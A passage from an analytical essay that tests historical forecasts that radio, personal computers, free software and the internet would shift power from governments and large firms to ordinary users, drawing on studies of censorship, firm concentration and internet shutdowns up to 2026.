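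Foreign stations did weaken a government's control over what its people heard. But the BBC was also a large organisation, and an Italian with a hidden receiver could choose between it and Italian radio but had no way to speak on either. Community stations, which local groups run, come closer to what Brecht wanted because listeners can become presenters. They usually broadcast at low power, though, so they cannot reply to a national network before the same audience.

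### The five tests

| Test | United States from 1922 | Germany from 1923 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread | Receivers yes, transmitters no | Receivers yes, transmitters no |
| Capability | People could hear distant speakers but rarely address the public | The same |
| Power relative to states | Little sign of a gain, since the state licensed every station | Lost, especially after 1933 |
| Power relative to firms | Lost to the networks, after a brief opening | Not the main issue, since the state took control |
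| Durability after about twenty years | No, two networks dominated by 1938 | No gain to preserve |

The RCA forecast of an open forum, where public opinion would decide who spoke, failed. No single company ever monopolised American radio, but NBC and CBS divided most of it between them, and the networks and their advertisers largely decided who got on the air. In Germany, a single party did monopolise radio. Brecht made a proposal, not a forecast, so it can't be judged by whether it came true.

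The 1922 editorial's forecast came true in part. The people who controlled the stations chose the speakers for millions of homes, and they kept that power for decades. Listeners did not stop thinking for themselves, although in Germany a shift of a few percentage points was enough to matter. Radio Age was right that whoever controlled the wires could control broadcasting, but it named the wrong company, AT&T, which sold its network to RCA's subsidiary two years later.

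## Did personal computers and free software shift power to their users?

There was some reason to expect a different outcome from personal computers than from radio, because their owners could write programs as well as run them, while radio listeners could only choose between stations that other people ran. Until the 1970s most computers were mainframes, large machines that governments, universities and big firms bought and specialists operated. Kits for small home computers went on sale in the mid-1970s. According to the Census Bureau, 8% of American households had a computer in 1984 and 51% in 2000.

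### Computer power to the people

The writer Ted Nelson self-published *Computer Lib* in 1974, with a raised fist on the cover and the message "You can and must understand computers NOW". He thought computer professionals hid behind jargon and used their machines to deceive the public, a practice he called "cybercrud". He mainly urged readers to learn about computers, but the book rested on a forecast that people who understood them would no longer have to take the professionals' word for what a machine could do.

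J.C.R. Licklider, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote in 1980 that "computer power to the people" was essential if most citizens were to follow government and take part in it. He pictured a network of home computers and television sets on which candidates, commentators and voters would hold discussions for months before an election. He did not claim that computing would be enough, and wrote only that the information revolution brought a key that "may open the door" to more participation. The journalist John Markoff went further in the magazine InfoWorld, predicting that within a few years the "puny device" on the desktop would be powerful enough to become "an effective equalizer".

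### Two forecasts about firms

Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler argued in the Harvard Business Review in 1958 that computers would recentralise management. They reasoned that large firms had delegated decisions to middle managers partly because top managers could not handle enough information. With computers, top managers could take back much of the planning, and many middle managers would lose status and discretion. Zannetos and Sertel (1970), in *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures*, listed Leavitt and Whisler among several researchers who expected centralisation, though by then the literature covered the full range of opinion.

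*Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (Malone, Yates and Benjamin, 1986), which became a well-known journal article the next year, predicted a shift away from large firms. A firm that needs a part can make it under its own managers' direction (a hierarchy) or choose among outside suppliers (a market). Suppliers usually produce more cheaply because they serve many buyers. But the buyer has to find them, compare their offers and guard against being cheated, so markets cost more to coordinate. Computers lower coordination costs for both, but markets benefit more because those costs are their main disadvantage.

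An invented example shows how the balance can tip when computers halve the cost of coordination.

| | Make in-house | Buy from a supplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production cost | 100 | 80 |
| Coordination cost before computers | 10 | 40 |
| Total before | 110 | 120 |
| Coordination cost after computers | 5 | 20 |
| Total after | 105 | 100 |

Their main example was airline booking. After airlines introduced computerised reservation systems, travel agents' share of bookings rose from 35% to 70%. But United and American Airlines owned the two systems. United's first version let agents book only United flights, and American's listed every airline but put American's flights first. Other airlines and the federal regulator eventually forced both owners to drop the bias, but they kept charging rival airlines a significant fee.

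Malone and colleagues expected this to happen in other industries and advised companies to plan to earn money by running the market. So their forecast could come true without large firms losing power, because whoever runs a market can set terms for everyone in it, as the owners of online platforms later did.

### Winner's reply

*Mythinformation in the high-tech era* (Winner, 1984) quoted Licklider and Markoff as examples of what Winner considered a near-religious belief that computers and information would automatically improve the world. He broke the belief into four assumptions: people lack information, information is knowledge, knowledge is power, and wider access to information therefore makes society more democratic and equal.

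On the first two, he pointed out that the U.S. Army was turning away many recruits who could not read its manuals. More information would not help them unless someone taught them to use it, and computer enthusiasts were not known for demanding better-funded schools and libraries. He accepted that knowledge sometimes brings power, as when a citrus farmer knows that frost is coming, but argued that people can also understand their situation well and be unable to change it. He also argued that citizens might be ignoring politics because they had few chances to influence policy or because the choices on offer were dull, and that a home computer would fix neither problem.

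He answered the "equalizer" claim by pointing to relative power. Revolutionaries had once thought that arming the people would be enough to overthrow their rulers, but the better-equipped side crushed the Paris Commune in 1871. He wrote that someone with a personal computer was no more a match for the National Security Agency than someone with a hang glider was for the U.S. Air Force. This argument is convincing about whether users could defeat a stronger opponent, but weaker about whether they could evade one, which encryption would later test.

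Winner countered with his own forecast that computers would mainly benefit transnational corporations, government bureaucracies, intelligence agencies and the military. He thought any computer revolution would have "a distinctly conservative character". He worried that people whose banking, shopping and mail left digital traces would learn to avoid doing anything a computer might detect. He did not think any of this was inevitable, but thought preventing it would take deliberate political effort, which the enthusiasts rarely proposed.

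### What local governments did with their computers

Winner's best evidence came from *Computers and politics* (1982), a book by James Danziger, William Dutton, Rob Kling and Kenneth Kraemer. It grew out of a project at the University of California, Irvine, that ran from 1973 to 1978. In 1975 the researchers sent questionnaires to the chief executives and computing managers of 403 American cities with at least 50,000 people and 310 counties with at least 100,000. About 80% of the cities and 70% of the counties replied.

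In *The Political Character of Computing Developments* (1981), Kling and Kraemer used the survey to compare two views of why governments computerise. In the first, which they called managerial rationalism, governments buy computers to serve citizens, so most of the computing would go into services that widen people's choices. In the second, reinforcement politics, computers serve whoever is already dominant, so governments would spend more on administration and on control over departments and residents.

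*The Political Character of Computerization in Service Organizations* (Kraemer and Kling, 1985) tested which view fitted better by listing 264 kinds of computer application that at least one local government had used. It classified each by whether it supported a direct service to the public or internal administration, and by whether it gave the government a high or low degree of control over residents or staff. Software for dispatching fire engines, for example, helps to deliver a service. Software for processing traffic tickets also deals directly with the public, but governments often used it to catch people who had not paid. A typical city or county ran just over 30 applications, so its mix could have differed a good deal from that of the full list.

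| Kind of application | Share of the 264 available | Approximate share of those adopted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct service, high control | 20% | 20% |
| Direct service, low control | 19% | 12% |
| Administration, high control | 21% | 17% |
| Administration, low control | 40% | 51% |

Governments adopted fewer low-control services and many more routine administrative applications than one would expect from the list. Policing was the largest use of computers outside finance and administration. About 72% of the cities and 97% of the counties had at least one police application, and 54% of police applications supported patrol and detective work rather than crime prevention or community relations. Federal grants had paid for police systems, planning databases, and systems that referred people to social services. When the grants ended, local governments stopped paying for the planning and referral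 systems.

It also mattered who ran the computers. Low-control services made up 7.6% of applications in the 142 cities where the finance department was in charge, and 10.3% in the 59 cities with an independent computing department.

The differences in the table are modest, and the list of 264 was not a neutral baseline because governments had already chosen everything on it. Residents may also have wanted what they got, since Kling and Kraemer noted that American citizens had long asked local government for cheap administration and law enforcement. The survey is therefore better evidence for reinforcement than for citizens losing power. Computers helped governments do more of what they already did, and few governments used them to give residents more say.

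Dutton and Kraemer (1977), in *Technology and Urban Management*, looked for a shift of power inside the same governments. They found that 43% of chief executives often or very often received computer-generated reports from their departments, while elected legislators received far fewer. Even a crude report could be useful. One city listed its employees by pay and found that police officers dominated the top of the list, which gave it evidence of a problem with fairness.

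Executives who used more of this information were more likely to believe that computers had improved their decisions and their control over staff, even after Dutton and Kraemer adjusted for how much each executive liked computers. How much computing a government did overall made no difference to these answers. Executives tended to benefit where they, rather than the departments, controlled decisions about computing.

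But these were the executives' own impressions, and Dutton and Kraemer claimed only indirect support for a shift of power. The survey was also done before most offices had personal computers. The finding that computing strengthened those who already ran the organisation was still influential, and the information scholar Philip Agre later built it into his amplification model.

### Smaller firms, then larger ones

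In the early 1990s Malone and colleagues seemed to be right, since economic activity in the United States had been shifting to smaller firms. In *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994), Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors used industry-level data and four measures of firm size to test whether computers were partly responsible. They found that after an industry invested in information technology, its average firm shrank, and that the effect was strongest two to three years later.

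The average firm can shrink without large firms losing power. Suppose a manufacturer with 10,000 employees outsources its cleaning, payroll and deliveries to 20 contractors with 100 employees each, and keeps 8,000 employees of its own. The average firm shrinks from 10,000 employees to 476, but the manufacturer may still dictate terms to all 20 contractors.

Sales in the United States had been concentrating in the largest firms since 1980. Bessen (2017), in *Information Technology & Industry Concentration*, found that industries that relied more on proprietary IT systems, which firms keep for their own use, were more concentrated and were concentrating faster. In those industries the four largest firms also pulled further ahead of the rest in plant size, productivity and profit margins.

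*Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proposes that computers let a firm copy the routines of its most efficient branch to all the others, much as the pharmacy chain CVS copied one digital system to 4,000 pharmacies. Sales can then grow faster than the workforce. In census data on about 5,000 American firms, greater investment in information technology was associated with higher sales, greater market concentration and a smaller share of revenue going to workers.

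In a summary of an earlier version of this work, Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang reported that, from 2004 to 2013, every extra $60 of spending on information technology per worker was associated with about $1 million more revenue per firm and two more employees. Every 1% increase in this spending per worker was associated with a 0.1% fall in labour's share of revenue. The gain in sales rose with firm size and was clearly different from zero only for the larger firms. In the later version, they describe the effects on employment as smaller and more ambiguous.

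The researchers think the relationship is causal. They used the share of desk workers in each industry as an instrumental variable, the method Rubin applied to printing, with a similar weakness. Industries with many desk workers, such as finance, may have concentrated for other reasons, including changes in regulation. National concentration can also be a poor guide to what customers experience. When a chain opens a shop in a town that had only one, the chain's national share rises, but people in the town have more choice.

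The 1994 and 2023 results are compatible, because the first covers average firm size in an earlier period and the second covers large firms' gains after they had learned to copy their systems across many locations. Together they suggest that computers first favoured smaller firms, or at least more contracting out, and later favoured leading firms.

The evidence for Leavitt and Whisler's forecast about power inside firms is mixed. Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen (2014) examined information technology and communication technology separately in firms in the United States and seven European countries. Software that gave people information for their own work, such as design tools for production workers, was associated with more autonomy for them, while internal networks that made it easier to consult the boss were associated with less. A firm that bought both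 could therefore shift some decisions to workers and others to managers, so a forecast about computers in general was bound to be partly wrong.

Winner had expected the already powerful to gain most, but the personal computer also made new companies powerful. When IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, it bought the operating system, the program that runs all the others, from Microsoft, then a small company. Other manufacturers soon copied the machine and IBM lost control of the design, but Microsoft kept control of the operating system. Programmers wrote for the system with the most users, and users chose the system with the most programs. This is a network effect, in which a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. In 1999 a federal judge found that Microsoft had held more than 90% of the market for operating systems on computers of this type in every year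 of the previous decade.

In 2005 Windows users could still install almost any program without Microsoft's permission. But few could change Windows itself, because Microsoft did not release the source code, the text that programmers write and edit.

### Stallman and copyleft

*The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* (Kelkar, 2026) describes how the main customers in the first decades of computing were research labs and other organisations that did much of their own programming. Manufacturers often sent them the source code so that they could adapt it.

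The most influential shared system was Unix, which Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie had working at AT&T's Bell Labs by 1970. AT&T had little idea what to do with it, according to Kelkar, and licensed it to universities for between $150 and $800 with no royalties. This sharing depended partly on a 1956 antitrust settlement that kept AT&T out of most of the computer business. When the company's break-up in 1984 freed it to sell Unix commercially, it raised the price and tightened the terms.

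Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, wanted to change a printer's software so that it would tell people about paper jams, but he could not get the source code. In 1983 he announced GNU, a project to write a Unix-like system that everyone could share. He wanted every user to be free to run a program for any purpose, study and change it, and pass on copies of the original or the changed version. By "free" he meant liberty, so sellers could still charge.

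If Stallman had simply given the code away, a company could have changed it and sold the result without the source. His solution was a copyleft licence. The best known is the GNU General Public License, first published in 1989.

1. A programmer writes a program and automatically owns the copyright, so nobody else may copy or change it without permission.
2. The programmer publishes the source code and gives everyone permission to use, change and share it.
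3. The permission has a condition. Anyone who distributes the program, or a changed version of it, must make the source code available to the recipients under the same licence.
4. The recipients therefore have the same rights as the person who gave them the program, and owe the same duty to the next recipient.
5. Someone who distributes the program and breaks the condition loses permission and infringes copyright, so the copyright holder can sue.

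Copyright normally lets a seller stop people from sharing a program, but a copyleft licence uses it to keep the program free to share. *Free software production as critical social practice* (2013) describes copyleft as law that private parties made for themselves. Other programmers preferred permissive licences, which let a company keep its changes secret.

### How the code spread without freeing most users

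In 1991 Linus Torvalds, a Finnish student, released Linux, the core of an operating system, and soon put it under Stallman's licence. Linux now runs on all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and, as part of Google's Android system, on most smartphones. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out servers that run it.

The licence did not give most people control over these systems, partly because its main requirement, to share source code, applies only when someone distributes a copy. A company that speeds up a copyleft database must offer the improved source code to customers who buy copies, but it can keep the improvement secret if it runs the program on its own servers and sells access over the internet. A variant called the Affero licence requires companies to offer the source code to people who use a modified program over a network, but Linux and many other widely used programs do not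 use it.

Hardware makers could also stop users from running modified software. TiVo's television recorders used Linux, and the company published the source code, but the recorders would not run a version that a customer had changed. Stallman's foundation added a rule against this to the third version of the licence in 2007. Torvalds kept Linux on the second version, so phone makers can use Linux and still lock the phone. Google also keeps its app store and many of Android's other services closed. A phone owner may therefore have a legal right to much of the source code but no practical way to change how the phone works.

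Kelkar concludes that the free software movement failed in its original aim of freeing computer users and freed developers instead. He draws on the anthropologist Christopher Kelty, who wrote in 2013 that "there is no free software" and that the problem it was meant to solve remained. Kelty meant that people still shared source code, but for a different purpose. Kelkar thinks this happened because the world changed around the movement, not because anyone betrayed it.

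The kind of person using computers changed greatly. In a 1970s research lab, the user was often a programmer, so the right to change the code was very valuable. By the 2000s, a typical user was someone sending messages from a phone, who had the same legal right but could rarely use it. These users were affected more by who held their data and who decided which apps they could install.

Developers gained much more, and their gain has lasted. In 1983 a programmer usually needed an employer or a university to get a good operating system and the tools to write software for it. Today anyone with an ordinary computer and an internet connection can get both without payment or permission. Nobody can withdraw Linux's licence from people who comply with it, so versions from the 1990s are still free to use and change.

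Developers can also leave an owner they dislike by copying the code and continuing it as a separate project, which programmers call forking. After Oracle acquired the OpenOffice office programs, many of the volunteers left in 2010 and continued the work as LibreOffice. People who cannot program benefit too, because they can switch to the new version. In *Two Bits*, Kelty considers habits of this kind, such as sharing code and coordinating collaboration, more significant than the software itself.

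But large companies also use free software, and they have more staff and machines to exploit it. When the company behind Redis, a popular database, adopted a more restrictive licence in 2024, developers quickly forked it with backing from Amazon and Google, among others. An essayist in Logic Magazine points out that startups have raised hundreds of millions of dollars for businesses built on open-source software, and that Microsoft, once an enemy of open source, now funds key projects. The essayist writes that whether this counts as success depends on what open source is for. Developers clearly gained freedom to act without permission, but it is much harder to show that they gained power relative to the largest technology firms.

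### Scoring the forecasts

| Test | Computers, from about 1975 | Free software, from 1983 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread | Yes, half of American households by 2000 | Yes, though mostly inside other companies' products |
| Capability | Yes for writing, calculating and programming, but not for a greater say in government | Yes for developers, but few others could change the code |
| Power relative to states | Little sign of a gain | Little sign of a gain |
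| Power relative to firms | IBM lost ground, but Microsoft and other large firms gained | Developers gained some independence, and most users did not |
| Durability after about twenty years | Owners could still install what they liked, but had no lasting gain on large organisations | Yes for developers |

Nelson's forecast came true in part. Ordinary people no longer needed a specialist to use a computer, but a few companies decided how its most important software worked. Licklider's forecast is too vague to judge because it is unclear who would lose power. Markoff's "equalizer" forecast was wrong, since large organisations also bought computers and gained at least as much from them.

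Leavitt and Whisler's counter-forecast partly came true, because top managers gained control from some kinds of computing but not others. The forecast of a shift from hierarchies to markets also partly came true, as business moved towards smaller firms but later became more concentrated. Winner's counter-forecast largely came true for firms, although he did not foresee that some of the most powerful would be newcomers. Whether his warning about surveillance came true depends on what governments and companies did with the internet.

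Stallman's hope that free software would free its users came true in part. People who could program gained that freedom and have kept it for more than thirty years.

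## Did the internet weaken governments?

The internet put computer users in touch with one another by linking separate networks through shared technical rules, and it spread from universities to the general public in the 1990s. Licklider had hoped that networked computers would draw citizens into politics. The best-known forecasts about the internet went further and predicted that governments would lose control over what people read and said.

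### Four forecasts, from 1989 to 2000

In June 1989 Ronald Reagan, who had left office that January, said in London that technology would make it harder and harder for a state to control the information its people received. He predicted that the "Goliath of totalitarianism" would fall to "the David of the microchip". Communism in Eastern Europe began to collapse within months, and Kalathil and Boas (2003) note in *Open Networks, Closed Regimes* that many people thought this had proved him right.

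The best-known slogan came from John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties campaigner: "The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it". O'Toole (2021) traced it to a book that Howard Rheingold published in September 1993, in *Quote*, a message to a mailing list on American English. Gilmore told Giganews that he had been talking about Usenet, a system of discussion groups in which each computer copied messages to several others, so a message that one operator refused to carry usually arrived through another. People soon applied the slogan to the whole internet.

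John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996) in response to an American law that banned indecent material online. He told governments that they had no moral right to rule people online and no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". He argued that people online had no bodies to coerce and lived under many jurisdictions at once. The guard posts that China, Germany, the United States and others were putting up might work "for a small time", he wrote, but not once digital media covered the world. In 1997 the Supreme Court, itself a branch of government, struck down the indecency rules Barlow opposed.

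In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, Clinton (2000) asked Congress for permanent normal trade relations with China. He said that China's attempts to crack down on the internet were like trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall" and only proved how much the technology threatened the status quo. The number of internet addresses in China had risen from 2 million to 9 million in a year. Clinton conceded that trade would not guarantee political reform, but said that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand".

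The journalist Robert Wright, quoted by Kalathil and Boas, thought resistance to the internet's political logic would probably be futile "within a decade or two". *The Sovereign Individual* (1997) predicted that digital money would cost governments much of their tax revenue.

### Three less hopeful forecasts

David Ronfeldt, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, wrote a paper in 1991 on what he called "cyberocracy", or rule by way of information. In the revised version, *Cyberocracy Is Coming* (Ronfeldt, 1992), he argued that control of information would become a dominant source of power and might produce new democratic, totalitarian and hybrid governments. In business, he had already seen some top managers use computers to control more of the firm directly, and junior staff in other firms use them to challenge decisions. His warning was sensible, but it is hard to see what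 outcome would have proved it wrong.

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that what people can do online depends on the design of the internet's software and hardware, which he called its code, and that engineers can change this design. A website in 1995 usually did not know who its visitors were or where they lived. Lessig thought this was a design choice that could be reversed, whereas Barlow had treated it as permanent. Lessig expected businesses to build tools for identifying customers, which governments could then use to enforce their laws. He thought cyberspace would become "a perfect tool of control" if nobody intervened.

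Shanthi Kalathil and Taylor Boas studied what governments were doing in China, Cuba, Singapore, Vietnam, Burma, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt, and sorted internet use in each country into four areas: civil society, politics and the state, the economy, and international contacts. They criticised the optimists for relying on isolated stories of online protest and for assuming that the network would stay as hard to control as it had been at first.

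China had encouraged the internet to spread quickly through the market while filtering it, monitoring users and relying on people to censor themselves. Cuba had limited access and decided centrally who got it. Kalathil and Boas also described ways the internet could strengthen a regime. Online government services might make citizens more satisfied, and if a website exposed corrupt local officials, the central government could take credit for punishing them. They concluded that the internet was not necessarily a threat to authoritarian rule, though some uses of it might contribute to political change later.

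### How a state controls a network

When someone in Kyrgyzstan opens a foreign website, the request goes first to an internet provider and then through a gateway that connects the country's networks to those abroad. The provider can refuse to look up the site's address, discard traffic to it, or cut a connection after reading its unencrypted part. A government that licenses providers can order them to block sites in any of these ways.

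Gilmore's slogan assumes that there is another route. If a hundred companies run their own links abroad and ten of them block a site, customers can switch to the other ninety. But if all hundred must send their traffic through one state company and that company blocks the site, switching providers doesn't help. Kyrgyzstan made this change in July 2025, according to *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the latest edition of an annual report from Freedom House, an American non-profit that rates countries' freedom. The president ordered every provider to route international traffic through ElKat, a company that the authorities had nationalised that month.

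Some people get round blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts their traffic and sends it through a computer elsewhere. Encryption hides what they are reading, but often not that they are using a VPN. In March 2026 Russian authorities reportedly told providers to bar people who used one. Russia also drew up a list of services, including state media and a state-owned messaging app, that should keep working when the rest of the internet is off. But during restrictions in May 2026, people could not reach some of the listed sites.

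A government can also control online speech by punishing the companies that host it, without interfering with traffic. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) describes a market with hundreds of local social media sites, far more dispersed than the American one. The state made each site responsible for its users' posts, with fines or closure as penalties, and individual sites employed up to 1,000 censors. The large number of sites did not decentralise power because they all answered to the same government.

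Democracies regulate platforms too. In February 2026, India cut the time platforms have to remove posts flagged by the authorities from 36 hours to three, which leaves them little time to check whether a complaint is justified. Australia banned under-16s from major social media platforms in December 2025, and companies had deleted about 5 million accounts by March. Yet 85% of the under-16s in one early survey said they were still using social media. Australian teenagers may be better evidence for Gilmore's slogan than Chinese dissidents, partly because they don't risk jail for evading the ban.

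Laws that tie accounts to real identities weaken Barlow's argument that people online have no bodies. China has required real-name registration since at least 2012. Turkey's parliament passed a bill in April 2026 that would enforce social media age limits through a government identity portal, though the bill had not completed the approval process by the end of May. It would in effect link every account to a named person, in a country that routinely jails people for what they post.

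Governments also crowd out posts they dislike by flooding sites with their own. King and colleagues cite an estimate of 250,000 to 300,000 "50 cent party members", people who post on the Chinese government's behalf. In a 2017 paper, the same three researchers estimated that the government fabricated about 448 million social media comments a year, and found that most of them changed the subject or praised the country instead of arguing with critics. Readers have limited time, so distraction can work even when the critical post stays up. Of the 21 indicators in Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025*, the one for manipulation of online information by governments and other powerful actors has worsened the most consistently over 15 years.

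The bluntest way for a government to control the internet is to turn it off. During mass protests in January 2026, Iranian authorities imposed a near-total shutdown for 20 days while security forces killed thousands of people. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, the authorities cut off most of the population for about 88 days. Shutdowns also hurt the government and the businesses it depends on, so Iran created two classes of user. By May, providers were selling "Internet Pro" packages at five times the normal price to people who agreed to surveillance.

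Satellite internet can bypass national gateways, and governments have begun to disrupt it. In *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, a report for the campaign group Access Now, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) counted 14 shutdowns of satellite services in 2025, up from four in 2024. Iran jammed signals from the provider Starlink.

Internet shutdowns do not always save a government. Egypt's rulers cut off the internet for several days in early 2011, and President Hosni Mubarak fell that February. Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, lost power in the 2024 uprising despite shutdowns. In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, which helped set off protests that brought down the prime minister within a week.

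### What Chinese censors delete

King, Pan and Roberts observed censorship directly. Chinese censors mostly read posts by hand, so there was a delay before a post disappeared. The researchers' software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese sites in the first half of 2011, then checked repeatedly whether each was still there. They collected 3,674,698 posts on 85 topics, from the artist and dissident Ai Weiwei to an online video game, and drew 127,283 at random for closer analysis.

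They tested whether the censors were trying to suppress criticism or to prevent people from organising. The pattern of deletions fitted the second aim. Even scathing criticism of leaders and policies did not make a post more likely to be deleted. But when discussion surged around an event that might bring people on to the streets, censors removed posts supporting the government as well as posts criticising it.

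This result supports part of what the optimists expected. Chinese people could harshly criticise their rulers in front of a large audience, which few could have done before the internet. But this did not threaten the Party's power as long as it could stop critics from acting together, and tolerating complaints may even have helped it find out where people were unhappy.

The study covers only posts that had got past the blocking of foreign sites and automatic keyword filters, and it cannot count posts that people were too cautious to write. Its data come from 2011, before Xi Jinping became leader and tightened controls.

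### Would people read uncensored news if they could?

Clinton assumed that Chinese people wanted what the censors were hiding. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. The researchers gave some of the students free tools to get past the censorship and followed the students for 18 months. They also encouraged some of those with access to read foreign news for a few months by rewarding correct answers to quizzes about it.

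In an experiment with students in China, free access to a tool for bypassing censorship had almost no effect on its own. Nearly half the students who received the tool never used it, and those who did rarely looked at foreign news. Students who were also rewarded for reading blocked news sites kept reading them after the rewards stopped. According to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors*, a summary from Stanford University's SCCEI, students newly exposed to the uncensored internet were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64% more likely to consider studying abroad. They also became more pessimistic about China's economy and government.

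So foreign news did change minds, as the censors had thought it would, but the optimists were wrong to expect people to look for it. Students sometimes told others what they had learned, but not very often. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people get access and 5% of them read foreign news. If, for every ten people who learn something, one more hears it from them, only about 5,600 people end up informed. Chen and Yang concluded from their model that Chinese censorship could survive even if many citizens had uncensored access.

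The subjects were students in the capital, who were probably more curious about foreign news than most people, so demand elsewhere could be even lower. But the researchers measured attitudes and intentions in ordinary times, and demand might rise sharply in a crisis, when it would matter most to the government.

### Phones, protest and trust

Two larger studies give the forecasts more support. In *Liberation Technology* (2020), Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei combined maps of mobile phone coverage across Africa from 1998 to 2012 with records of where protests took place. Phone companies may build masts in places already prone to protest, so the economists used lightning as an instrumental variable. Coverage spread more slowly where storms were frequent because lightning damages equipment.

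"Liberation Technology: Mobile Phones and Political Mobilization in Africa" found that mobile phones increased protest only during economic downturns. People with phones reacted more strongly to bad economic news and were more influenced by their neighbours' decisions to take part. This is an example of amplification, since phones helped people act on grievances they already had. The study used differences in lightning frequency to estimate the effect of phones, because lightning damages phone masts and slows the spread of coverage. But storms may also affect farming and electricity, so this method has the same possible weakness as the use of distance from Mainz in research on printing.

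Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), used Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. They compared changes in opinion between regions that gained 3G, the first kind of mobile network fast enough for easy internet use, and regions that did not. On average, approval of government fell as 3G arrived. The fall was larger where the state censored newspapers and television but not the internet. 3G had no effect where the state censored the internet.

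That result supports both Reagan and his critics. People who could get uncensored information came to trust their rulers less, and 3G made them more aware of real corruption. But governments that censored the internet escaped the effect, and these were often the ones Reagan and Clinton had in mind. In Europe, governing parties lost votes as 3G spread, and populist parties were the only opposition parties to gain.

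Disapproval and protest don't necessarily reduce a government's power, though. An unpopular government can stay in office for decades if nobody can vote it out, and a protest can lead to a massacre, as it did in Iran. Disapproval weakens governments more directly in democracies, where unpopular politicians lose their jobs.

### The latest figures

Freedom House scores countries out of 100 on access, censorship and users' rights. By its count, global internet freedom fell in the year to May 2026, the sixteenth annual decline in a row. Vesteinsson reports that conditions worsened in 16 of 38 countries and improved in eight. Iran had the largest decline and joined China and Myanmar among the worst places to be online, while Estonia was the freest.

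Comparisons with earlier years have become less reliable. Freedom House's 2025 edition covered 72 countries and found that internet freedom had declined in 27 of them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year*. Freedom House then paused its coverage of 34 countries. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, explain that cuts to American government funding also forced it to rely on staff-written summaries, with outside experts advising on only some countries. They report that 9.1% of the world's internet users live in countries it rates free. That share may be too low, since it would exclude users in any free countries that Freedom House no longer rates.

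The United States is still rated free, with 73 points, but would be rated partly free if it lost four points. Reasons for its score include mass surveillance of online activists who opposed immigration enforcement in Minnesota and prosecutions of journalists who covered the protests.

Rosson and Anthonio counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. These include blocks on single platforms as well as complete blackouts. Myanmar had 95 and India 65, together just over half of the total. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 shutdowns, and 64 were linked to protests. In 2016, when the count began, 28 countries had shutdowns, according to The Wire's *India, Asia Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* (2026).

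Some of that growth probably comes from better detection and from the internet's spread to places that previously had none. A count of incidents also doesn't measure how long they last or how many people they affect. In the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), India had by far the most shutdowns, but most of them affected single districts. China had the most days of shutdown because of one very long block.

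These declines are evidence that governments can restrict the internet, but not that the internet made them more repressive. Freedom of all kinds has fallen for 20 years in a row, according to Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026), and the same governments that censor websites also jail opponents and rig elections.

### Democracies and autocracies

| Test | Democracies | Autocracies |
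| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread | Yes | Yes in most, including more than a billion users in China |
| Capability | Yes, people can publish and organise cheaply | In part, since people can often complain but organising is dangerous |
| Power relative to states | Some gain, since voters learn more about their rulers and can remove them, but states have gained new means of surveillance | Brief gains during some uprisings, and otherwise little or a loss |
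| Power relative to firms | Not what these forecasts promised, and a few platforms now host much of the discussion | The same, though the platforms also answer to the state |
| Durability after about twenty years | Mostly, with some recent losses | No, as governments learned to control the network |

Reagan's forecast came partly true. Many states found it harder to control information, at least for a while. But few people in Eastern Europe had internet access when communism fell there, and the Chinese Communist Party is still in power. Gilmore's slogan also came partly true, since a determined user can often get round a block, though most people do not try.

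Barlow's forecast failed because governments had plenty of ways to enforce their laws online. Clinton's forecast also failed. Twenty years after his speech, China had an enormous internet and the most extensive censorship system in the world. Supporters of his trade policy could reply that China would have been no freer without it, but the forecast would still be wrong. Wright's deadline has also passed without his forecast coming true.

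Ronfeldt's forecast is too vague to score. Kalathil and Boas were right about the eight countries they studied, none of which has become a stable democracy. Egypt came closest, but its army took power again in 2013. Lessig was right that governments would learn to regulate the internet by changing its design and pressuring companies, although their control is still far from perfect.

Winner's older warning, that people would learn to avoid anything a computer might detect, has largely come true in the harshest autocracies. In early 2026, Iranian authorities jailed people just for posting criticism on social media. The Washington think tank CNAS (2020) argues that AI surveillance lets such governments track opponents more widely and less intrusively than the East German secret police could. The Chinese posts from 2011 show that people may still speak up under surveillance if they think the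 censors are looking for something else.

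## Did the internet weaken large companies?

In the 1990s writers also predicted that the internet would end the dominance of television networks, publishers and other middlemen. Reaching a large audience had required a printing works, a transmitter or a chain of shops. The internet could copy and deliver almost anything at next to no cost, so the companies that owned the presses, transmitters and shops seemed unnecessary.

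### What the forecasters expected

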